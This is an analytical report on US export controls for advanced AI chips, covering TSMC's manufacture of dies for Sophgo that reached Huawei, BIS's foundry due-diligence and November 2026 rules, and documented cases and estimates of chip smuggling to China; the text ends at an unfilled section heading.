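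A foundry learns about a chip mainly from its layout and what the customer says about it. The chip's legal status depends on its performance and who will use it, and neither is specified in the layout. Performance depends partly on the finished chip's clock speed and how many of its arithmetic units are switched on, which the designer can decide after the foundry has finished its work. Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas write in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* that foundries found it very difficult to detect false statements about performance.

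TSMC makes a similar argument to its investors. Its 2024 annual report, quoted in Jackson's *TSMC* (2025), says that the company's role in the supply chain "inherently limits our visibility" into how its products are used, so it cannot fully ensure that nobody diverts them. According to UDN's *美要堵台積電供貨紅鏈漏洞 管制陸企透過空殼公司買晶片*, a Taiwanese news article from June 2026, the latest annual report repeats this point and warns that whether a chip is controlled often depends on features that a foundry may be unable to verify independently.

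Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the statement about users is surely correct, because TSMC cannot track a wafer once it has left for a customer's packaging firm.

The statement about performance is less convincing in this case. Patel and colleagues report that a Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910Cs delivers 300,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. That comes to about 781 trillion for each processor and 391 trillion for each of its two dies. These rates already include the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so for one die:

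TPP ≈ 391 × 16 ≈ 6,250

The die has a performance density of about 9.4 and exceeds both October 2023 limits (4,800 for total processing performance and 5.92 for performance density). The dies in the older 910B may well have run more slowly, but even at two-thirds of this speed, their density would have been about 6.3, still over the limit.

So a die like this needed a licence for any customer in China, whether or not Huawei was behind the order. TSMC could have found the problem by working out roughly how powerful the chip was, even if it believed what Sophgo told it.

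TSMC had some means of testing Sophgo's claims, since it knew the exact area of the die and could estimate the number of transistors. It later checked the computing power of certain Chinese customers' designs to show that they fell outside the controls, a route that BIS closed on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). These later checks suggest that testing Sophgo's claims was manageable, but they do not prove that TSMC could have done it unaided in 2023, because they may have relied on information from the customer or the packaging company.

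### Was TSMC deceived?

Nobody has published evidence that TSMC knew the dies were for Huawei. Sophgo was a separate company that had not been blacklisted, and Huawei had good reason to conceal its part. TSMC itself reported the matter to the US government. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that a foundry cannot tell from a design who originally developed it or who the end user will be.

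The same article argues that this order should still have raised an alarm. The die contained tens of billions of transistors, which makes a chip slow and expensive to develop, yet the customer was an obscure firm connected to the cryptocurrency business. The order was also very large. At 80 dies a wafer, 2.9 million dies would fill at least 36,000 wafers, or about 1,450 full carriers. Heim argued that the design was plainly meant for AI, so TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk that the dies would reach a firm like Huawei.

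Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had manufactured for Huawei only a few years earlier. In practice, this resemblance may be the weakest of the warning signs, because foundries promise to keep each customer's designs secret from the others, and the engineers handling Sophgo's order may never have seen Huawei's designs. TSMC could have run an automated comparison against the designs of listed companies, but there is no public indication that it did.

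On balance, TSMC was probably deceived about the user but had good reason to question the chip. The main unknown is what Sophgo told TSMC about the die's performance. TSMC's failure looks more forgivable if Sophgo supplied detailed but false specifications than if TSMC simply accepted a statement that the chip needed no licence and ignored what its own engineers could have told it.

The case did not settle whether other shell companies were doing the same thing. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues said they believed Huawei was still getting networking chips and server processors from TSMC through intermediaries, some of them made on the more advanced 5nm process. TSMC has not confirmed this. In June 2026, two US senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Andy Kim, were still urging BIS to stop Chinese firms from ordering AI chips through shell companies.

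### The American investigation

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Freifeld that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, because the regulations allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. A $1 billion fine would be twice the $500 million in wafers that SemiAnalysis estimated. Freifeld reported only a possible fine and noted that the department had taken no public action, although Patel and colleagues wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined" $1 billion.

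The usual first step is a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. As of early December 2026, no charge, settlement or fine against TSMC appears to have been made public. TSMC has said it is cooperating with the department.

Two settlements suggest the possible range of a fine. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, paid $300 million in 2023 over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, or about 27% of their value. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for unlicensed exports to SMIC worth about $126 million, or about twice their value. Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*, reports that this was the legal maximum. For $500 million of wafers, the fine would be about $136 million at Seagate's rate and about $1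 billion at the Applied Materials rate. American regulators can generally impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that the exporter knew of them, so evidence that Sophgo deceived TSMC might reduce a fine without ruling one out.

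## What must a foreign foundry prove about its customer?

Before January 2025, a foundry that received an order like Sophgo's had to investigate only if something about it looked suspicious. Under the foundry due-diligence rule that BIS (2025) published on 16 January, a company such as TSMC or Samsung must treat every logic chip made on a fairly modern process as a restricted AI chip, unless it can show one of a few specific facts about the chip or its designer. A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, makes fewer of these exceptions available to designers in China and several other countries.

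In October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and for those the foundry had to rely mostly on the customer's word. A customer could also order a modest die and hire a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeded the limits. Some contracts bar foundries from examining the customer's layout. The agency therefore based the new rule on facts that are harder to lie about. A foundry always knows which process node it used, and it can estimate the number of transistors in the finished package with the packaging company's help.

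### The presumption

The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if the foundry makes them at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. When a foundry or packaging company (OSAT) exports, reexports or transfers such a chip, it must presume that the chip falls under entry 3A090.a and that the designer intended it for data centres. The second presumption stops a foundry from relying on the lighter treatment of gaming chips. Neither presumption applies to servers and certain other computers, so the rule mainly matters when a foundry passes dies to a designer or a packaging company.

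TSMC has made 16nm chips in volume since about 2015, so the presumption covers accelerators and also processors for phones, laptops, network equipment and many newer cars.

Under the January 2025 text, a foundry could overcome the presumption by relying on an approved or authorized designer, by packaging the chip itself and counting the transistors, or by having an approved OSAT do both.

### Approved and authorized designers

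An approved designer is a company on a list that BIS publishes. The original list has 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Boeing, the payments company Block, and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek. A committee of government agencies decides which companies to add, based on factors such as the applicant's export record and its ability to prevent diversion, and can ask for an inspection first. Companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, are ineligible because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

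The designer tells the foundry the chip's total processing performance and performance density. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the usual case, in which the designer attests that the chip is below the limits. If the chip exceeds them, as Rubin does, the designer must say so, and the ordinary controls on 3A090.a chips apply.

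Authorized designers are companies that BIS has not vetted. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in groups A:1 or A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. Neither they nor their ultimate parents can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also agree to give the foundry information that it will pass to BIS.

The foundry reports to BIS every quarter what each authorized designer bought and in what quantity. It also completes a questionnaire about whether the designer is a legitimate business and whether any party to the order is on a government screening list. Other questions cover warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying. If a "yes" answer raises a concern that the foundry cannot resolve, it must investigate further before proceeding.

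BIS intended this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approved status, and would have stayed authorized for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026, so a designer that applies on the last day could remain authorized until late June 2027.

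### Counting transistors

A foundry can clear a chip from a designer without either status if the finished package has few enough transistors. Nobody counts them individually. The rule uses an estimate for each die:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Transistor density here means the number of transistors that the process node can fit into a square millimetre, so a designer cannot lower the result by leaving part of the die empty. The foundry or OSAT adds up the estimates for all the dies in the package, which prevents a customer from passing the test with several small dies and then packaging them together. The total must be below these limits:

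| Year of export or transfer | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule skips 2028, when the limit of 35 billion presumably continues to apply.

The foundry can attest to the total if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Otherwise, one of 24 approved OSATs must package the chip and attest to the total. The approved list includes Amkor and ASE, as well as the foundries TSMC and Samsung.

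The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo would have failed this test. Each measured 666 square millimetres, so it would have needed a density below 45 million transistors per square millimetre to stay under 30 billion transistors. TSMC's 7nm process fits about twice that density. Sophgo was Chinese, so it could not have been an approved or authorized designer either.

The transistor limits catch the largest AI accelerators but can miss smaller ones, although BIS considers a chip below the limits "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a performance density of 19.4. A chip of the same design with a tenth of the area, about 83 square millimetres, would have a TPP of roughly 1,600, just enough to fall under 3A090.a, but only about 8 billion transistors. The rule's formula would give a somewhat higher transistor count, but still far below 30 billion.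 If the chip passed the count, it would still be controlled, but the foundry would no longer have to presume so.

### The missing licence requirement

The foundry rule set out how a company should classify a chip, but the worldwide licence requirement for that chip came from the AI Diffusion Rule, published a day earlier. On 13 May 2025, two days before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

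Older controls still required a licence for chips bound for China. It was unclear whether a licence requirement would be enforced for customers elsewhere, such as a company in Singapore with no visible Chinese owner. TSMC had to presume that such a company's large die was an AI chip, but the presumption might have no practical effect if nobody enforced the licence requirement for Singapore. A decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, added to the confusion about enforcement, although that office cannot force BIS to enforce anything (Holland & Knight, 2026).

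BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the headquarters test for Chinese-owned subsidiaries but did not mention foundries. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned that Chinese firms could still use front companies to order custom chips from TSMC. In their 8 June letter about orders from Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, Senators Banks and Kim wrote that controls that companies can evade through the world's most advanced foundry "offer no meaningful protection" to American security, as quoted by The Standard.

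BIS published answers to common questions on 17 June and again left out foundries. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the agency a month later. She noted that the file's original name began with "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry due-diligence rule, and that BIS then changed the name without explanation. She argued that BIS had inadvertently removed the licence requirement that made the foundry rule effective.

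Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would break American rules. That is probably correct, but it doesn't address Warren's point. A foundry can obey a ban on supplying front companies only if it recognises them, and BIS wrote the foundry rule for cases in which the foundry fails to recognise them.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), took a milder view in a letter of 6 August. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule, but he saw a risk that a company might adopt the looser reading or later use it as a defence. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming the licence requirement or formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and add a separate requirement for foundries to section 744.23.

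Moolenaar's description is fairer to the foundries, though Warren's is closer to the legal problem. Warren cited a Politico report that the gap might be letting an unknown number of advanced chips reach China, but no confirmed case appears to be public. TSMC also had good reason to be cautious while the Commerce Department was investigating its work for Sophgo. But a rule that depends on such caution is fragile, because another foundry might accept more risk.

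### What changed on 19 November 2026

BIS took Moolenaar's second option. Section 744.23 now requires a licence to supply any destination with a 3A090.a chip made at an advanced node if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this requirement as a new provision, and the requirement no longer depends on the Diffusion Rule.

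BIS also stopped foundries and OSATs from using transistor counts to clear chips if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Foundries therefore have to check both locations. For example, they cannot use the transistor count for a designer in Taiwan with a Chinese parent or a designer in Singapore with a German parent.

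| Location of designer and ultimate parent | Can the foundry rely on the designer's statement? | Can a transistor count clear the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, or a country in A:1 or A:5 | Yes, if approved or authorized | Yes |
| China or another D:5 country | No | No |
| A D:1 or D:4 country, or one of the five named countries | Only if approved | No |
| Most other countries | Only if approved | Yes |

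Israel is an American ally with many chip designers, but it is outside groups A:1 and A:5, so a company headquartered there cannot be authorized. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Their larger chips now need a licence even if they never leave Taiwan. Their smaller chips may still be cleared by transistor count, depending on whether the rule makes an exception for Israel within group D:4, as earlier AI-chip controls did.

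### Three customers

Suppose NVIDIA, an approved American designer, orders a small networking chip and a batch of Rubin dies from TSMC. Once NVIDIA attests that the networking chip is below the performance limits, TSMC can treat it as an ordinary chip. The Rubin dies are 3A090.a items on any reading. Under the January 2025 rules, TSMC would have needed a licence exception to send them to a packaging company in Taiwan, and it could have used the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception because NVIDIA was approved. BIS never enforced that worldwide requirement, and the November rule's requirement applies only to chips from designers without approved or authorized status, so the new rule changes almost nothing for NVIDIA at the foundry stage.

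Suppose a Chinese company designs a smartphone processor that measures 110 square millimetres, and TSMC makes it on a node that fits 200 million transistors into each square millimetre, for an estimated count of 22 billion. Before 19 November, TSMC could package the chip in Taiwan, attest to that count and ship it to China without a licence, if no other restriction applied to the customer. TSMC can no longer use the count for Chinese designers, and BIS will not approve or authorize those designers. TSMC must therefore presume that the phone chip is a data-centre AI chip and obtain a licence to ship it, even if its real purpose is obvious. It is unclear how readily BIS would grant one.

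Suppose that a year-old company in Singapore, owned by an offshore holding company and funded from China, orders a 600-square-millimetre die on TSMC's 7nm process. The die has far more than 30 billion transistors, so under the January 2025 rules TSMC would have needed a licence to supply it. The suspension of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 put that requirement in doubt. The company could also have divided the work among smaller chips, each in its own package with fewer than 30 billion transistors, and an approved OSAT could have cleared them one by one.

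In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a 2026 report for the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, Lee Hyung-doo writes that one purpose of the November change is to stop this kind of splitting. Now either BIS must approve the Singapore company as a designer or TSMC needs a licence for the order. Either way, the US government can examine the company's ownership before TSMC ships anything, though it may still fail to find the Chinese investor.

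### Effects so far

The Financial Times reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Two people familiar with TSMC's instructions told Reuters that it had halted affected orders at 16nm and below unless the customers obtained licences. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese designers can generally still use the 28nm and 40nm processes, but not with HBM or advanced packaging. Those conditions appear stricter than the presumption requires, since it doesn't cover ordinary 28nm chips. TSMC has reason to be cautious because it may still be fined over Sophgo's orders.

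A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7nm process until the rule took effect. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. They may have been lawful, if the chips stayed within the performance limits, or TSMC's checks may have failed again. Either way, the Sophgo affair had not ended Chinese access to advanced foundries.

TSMC has also widened its checks beyond customers' parent companies to their major shareholders, operating locations, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks extend to orders placed through companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan, where a front company might hope to attract less attention.

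The concern in South Korea is lost business. Lee reports that six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean, including Samsung, Doosan Tesna and Nepes. Their power to clear chips had mainly helped small and medium-sized designers without approved status. The OSATs can still clear chips for a Korean or European designer, but not for one in Singapore or Malaysia. No public figures yet show how many orders the foundries and OSATs have stopped or lost.

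### Breadth and delay

The obvious problem for the chip industry is that the rule is too broad. It starts at a node more than ten years old and covers huge numbers of chips that nobody would use to train an AI model. The burden falls most heavily on small companies, because a large designer can join the approved list, while a start-up may lack the export record and lawyers it needs to apply.

BIS answered part of this objection in January 2025. Chip companies had asked for clearer instructions, and a foundry or packager can establish a chip's node and transistor count without trusting the customer. BIS also said that designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most orders would continue without a licence. It expected only 375 additional licence applications a year.

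That estimate is out of date because BIS made it when an ordinary phone chip from China or a small processor from Singapore could still avoid the licence requirement on the basis of its transistor count. Requiring licences for those chips too will produce more applications, unless customers go elsewhere. BIS could reduce the number by letting an independent laboratory certify low-performance chips, but that would again exempt chips on technical grounds, which BIS has just stopped doing, and a dishonest customer could submit one chip for testing and order another.

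Delay may be the more serious objection. Fifteen months after publishing the foundry rule, BIS postponed the rule's deadline, partly to give itself more time to process applications for approved status. Under the 180-day limit, an honest Dutch or Japanese designer could lose its authorized status simply because BIS had not reached a decision. BIS promised in 2025 that a refusal would not create a new licence requirement or prevent a company from obtaining individual licences. That promise offers less protection under the November rule, because a designer without either status now needs a licence for every 3A090.a chip it orders.

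BIS can move the deadline again, as it did in April. It gave foundries much less time to adjust in November, when the rule took effect the day it was published. Morrison Foerster notes a 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way. Advanced wafers usually spend several months in a plant, so many unfinished wafers could not have qualified. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Israel's position seems a likely topic for comments.

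### False ownership that the rule would still miss

The simplest way around the rule is to place the front company in an allied country. Until 31 December 2026, a designer headquartered in Taiwan can be authorized without government vetting if it has no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country and agrees to the reports. If a local director secretly holds the shares for a Chinese company, public records may show no Chinese parent. From that date the designer must apply for approval, which lets BIS investigate, but applying also gives the designer authorized status for up to 180 days. A front company with a finished design could receive a substantial batch of dies in that time.

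Companies can also use a chain of ownership to exploit a difference between the tests. The five countries added in November matter for the transistor count, but the January 2025 definition of an authorized designer excludes only parents in Macau and D:5 countries. Under that definition, a Taiwanese designer with a parent in Singapore could still be authorized. If the true owner is a Chinese company hidden behind the Singapore parent, the foundry has to trace ownership one layer further to find it.

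Control without ownership is harder to detect. A Chinese company might hold 30% of a designer, supply most of its funding through loans and choose its managers without being its parent. In its summary of the November rule, BIS tells foundries to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries, which could reveal such an arrangement. But BIS presents that duty as part of the new data-centre control, and the test for the foundry presumption covers only the designer's location and ultimate parent. National Law Review quotes BIS's concern that data-centre customers could escape the controls through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", and a chip designer could do the same.

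Some front companies have no ownership link to the real buyer. An independent firm can contract to order dies and deliver them to someone else, and a complete list of its shareholders would not reveal the buyer. The order would still be illegal if the chips were for a Chinese company, but the evidence would be in contracts, payments and shipping records that the foundry may never see. In such cases, TSMC's new checks on packaging companies and shipping routes are more useful than any search for a parent company.

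Approved status can also hide who a chip is for. Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek are on the approved list, and all three design custom chips for other companies. If one of them took on a client with a hidden Chinese backer, TSMC would receive the order from an approved designer with a good record and could rely on that designer's statement about the chip's performance. The designer would then have to find out who was behind the client.

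The reports to BIS do not cover approved designers, and they can expose a suspicious pattern only slowly. If TSMC ships dies to an authorized designer on 1 November, its report on that quarter is not due until 28 February, almost four months later.

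## How are finished chips diverted after they leave the factory?

Smugglers can buy finished accelerators without dealing with the foundry. In most known cases, someone bought servers or boards from an ordinary seller and then lied about where the hardware was going.

### From the packaging plant to the data centre

A packaging plant in Taiwan sends finished processors to a server assembler. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a market in which some customers buy directly from NVIDIA, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors, chiefly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer, selling instead to resellers around the world, many of them small firms. A server can therefore change hands three times between the assembler and the data centre,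 and freight forwarders and warehouses may hold it along the way.

NVIDIA and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" of it. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that it was highly probable, and a company cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. A foreign reseller is liable too, but American investigators usually need the host government's help to see its records.

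NVIDIA requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept inspections. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, these checks often fall to local salespeople at NVIDIA and Super Micro, who have an incentive to make the sale.

Making chips abroad removes another check. A company that ships goods from the United States must first file the details electronically, and both BIS and American customs can see the filing. A rack sent from Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia produces no such record, although American law applies to the rack. Customs officers in Taiwan and Malaysia see the shipment, but they enforce their own countries' laws. Until 19 November 2026 a sale like this usually needed no American licence either, so BIS might not have known that the rack existed.

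### What the prosecutions show

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, bought his chips inside the United States. His company, Hao Global, had been inactive for ten years when it began ordering NVIDIA H100 and H200 processors from a supplier in North Carolina in October 2024. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth and had paid $53 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors traced more than $50 million of Hsu's funding to companies and people with ties to China.

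The first deal was worth $10.8 million. Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the chips and sent shipping papers listing them as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 and went on to Hong Kong without a licence. Three months later, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, in what the US Attorney called the first conviction in an AI diversion case. The court set sentencing for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million of chips reached China, though news reports usually put the scheme at $160 million.

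The Super Micro case is much larger, and most of it is still allegation. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers, had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* adds that the alleged route ran through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan.

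The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of them assembled in the United States, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers were diverted in one burst between late April and mid-May 2025.

Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive an American inspector, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. The real servers had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering.

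Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the others remain unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and his case is pending. Chang remains a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

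Taiwanese authorities also charged several people in August 2026 with sending 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million, to China, allegedly using forklifts and shipping containers. If the servers were assembled in Taiwan, as most NVIDIA servers are, they could have reached China without passing through an American port.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may turn out to be a more important example, though so far it is only suspected of diverting chips to China. Authorities have spent more than two years investigating it, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Buying the chips for a data centre in Singapore was legal and needed no licence. In late November the United States put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, and NVIDIA says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

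NVIDIA's Jensen Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed it was happening and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

### How many chips reach China?

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The most thorough estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

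Epoch AI started with indictments and investigative reporting, which provide evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing. It then allowed for undetected smuggling. The low end of its range is therefore close to the documented total, and the rest of the range depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Some of the documented cases are unproven allegations.

The documented amount equals about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up a little over a third of China's total computing power at the median estimate, about a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. The low and high estimates could justify very different levels of spending on enforcement.

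CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024 alone, Quartz reports. The Financial Times used documents and people familiar with the deals to identify about $1 billion of smuggled NVIDIA chips in the three months to July 2025. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* describes a seller in Anhui province that offered ready-to-install racks of B200 processors for $489,000 each. NVIDIA replied that data centres built from smuggled parts make no technical or economic sense because it services only authorised products. The lack of service may make smuggled chips less useful, but people evidently still buy them.

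Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on informants. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain a gap in this direction, since smugglers have much more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs. But countries' trade figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, so the $3.2 billion gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it.

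Procurement records give much smaller but firmer numbers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into larger contracts.

### Would making the chips in America stop this?

Smugglers often obtain chips in the United States, which suggests that foreign factories are not the main cause of diversion. Hsu bought from a seller in North Carolina, and many of the servers in the Super Micro case were assembled in the United States. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 with shipping NVIDIA processors to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. On 1 October 2026, officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an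 indictment over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly took a similar route. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes these last two cases, which rest on charges rather than convictions, and points out that investigators had to reconstruct the shipments from paperwork months or years later.

These cases are a biased sample, so they don't prove that factory location is irrelevant. American prosecutors can most easily build cases around American sellers, bank accounts and warehouses. A server that went from a Taiwanese assembler to a Malaysian reseller and then to Shenzhen would leave far less evidence that they could obtain. The trade data don't show where the servers were built, so they can't establish whether factory location matters either.

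Diversion would still be possible if every accelerator were made in Arizona. Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore would still buy the chips, American exporters would still ship them lawfully, and a dishonest buyer could still send them on to China. American customs would gain a record of every chip that left the country and a chance to stop suspicious shipments. The seizure in Atlanta suggests this would help somewhat, but Hsu's first shipment left the country under a false description.

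Foreign manufacture probably makes diversion easier to hide, but diversion happens mainly because chips can be resold many times and few people check where they are afterwards. Moving factories to the United States would do little to change this. Better checks on buyers, or location checks built into the chips, would help wherever the chips were made.

### Sending H200s through the United States

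BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China uses American territory as a checkpoint for chips made abroad. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at 20,919.

BIS now reviews licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. It still presumes refusal if a seller wants to ship an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, but will consider the application if the seller brings the chip to the United States first. BIS also still presumes refusal for exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

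The laboratory that tests each shipment before export must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It can test a representative sample, provided that the laboratory itself chooses it. The applicant must also certify, among other things, that:

- exports to China will not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States;
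- the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users.

Testing would catch a seller who understated a chip's performance, which was the weak point when Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC, but it would not control where a chip goes after delivery. An approved Chinese company could pass its chips to a military supplier, and BIS would rely largely on that company's own screening to prevent this.

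The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Reuters reports that licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show approvals for nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026. Some approved chips may not have been delivered, and the figure may include chips weaker than the H200. But if most were H200s, Washington approved more computing power for China in those six months than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

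The United States can evidently make foreign-made chips pass through its territory when the buyer has no better option. Extending the requirement to all sales would be much harder. NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, and a customer in Japan would not want it shipped across the Pacific twice.

### Licences for six more countries

The rule of 19 November 2026 deals more directly with sales from one Asian country to another. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Department found that all five present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates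 with American investigators. BIS can add other countries.

A Taiwanese assembler that sells a rack to a Malaysian company must now tell BIS about the sale before shipping the rack. This gives BIS much of the information it would have if the rack left from an American port, and arguably more, because BIS can refuse the sale.

Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, so deliveries to Microsoft's data centres in Malaysia, for example, do not each need a licence application. The seller must instead send BIS a monthly report that names the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the final destination. National Law Review says each report is due on the first business day of the following month. The exemption relies heavily on the buyer having an American address, which Hao Global had. A similar shell company could order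 servers for delivery to Malaysia, and BIS might first see its name in a report several weeks after the servers had arrived. The seller would still have to investigate any warning signs, and an unknown company with no business history should raise several.

BIS set separate terms for the United Arab Emirates in July, when it moved the country into a more favourable group, although Holland & Knight list the licence requirement among the November changes. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, chips bound for the Emirates need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. The list covers government agencies, eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and any Emirati firms that BIS approves individually. The Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received approval for 270 days, until April 2027. After that,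 they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

The Emirati system relies on vetting a few buyers in advance. This is easier to supervise than thousands of separate sales, but a mistake about one approved company could affect a very large number of chips.

### Renting computing power instead of smuggling chips

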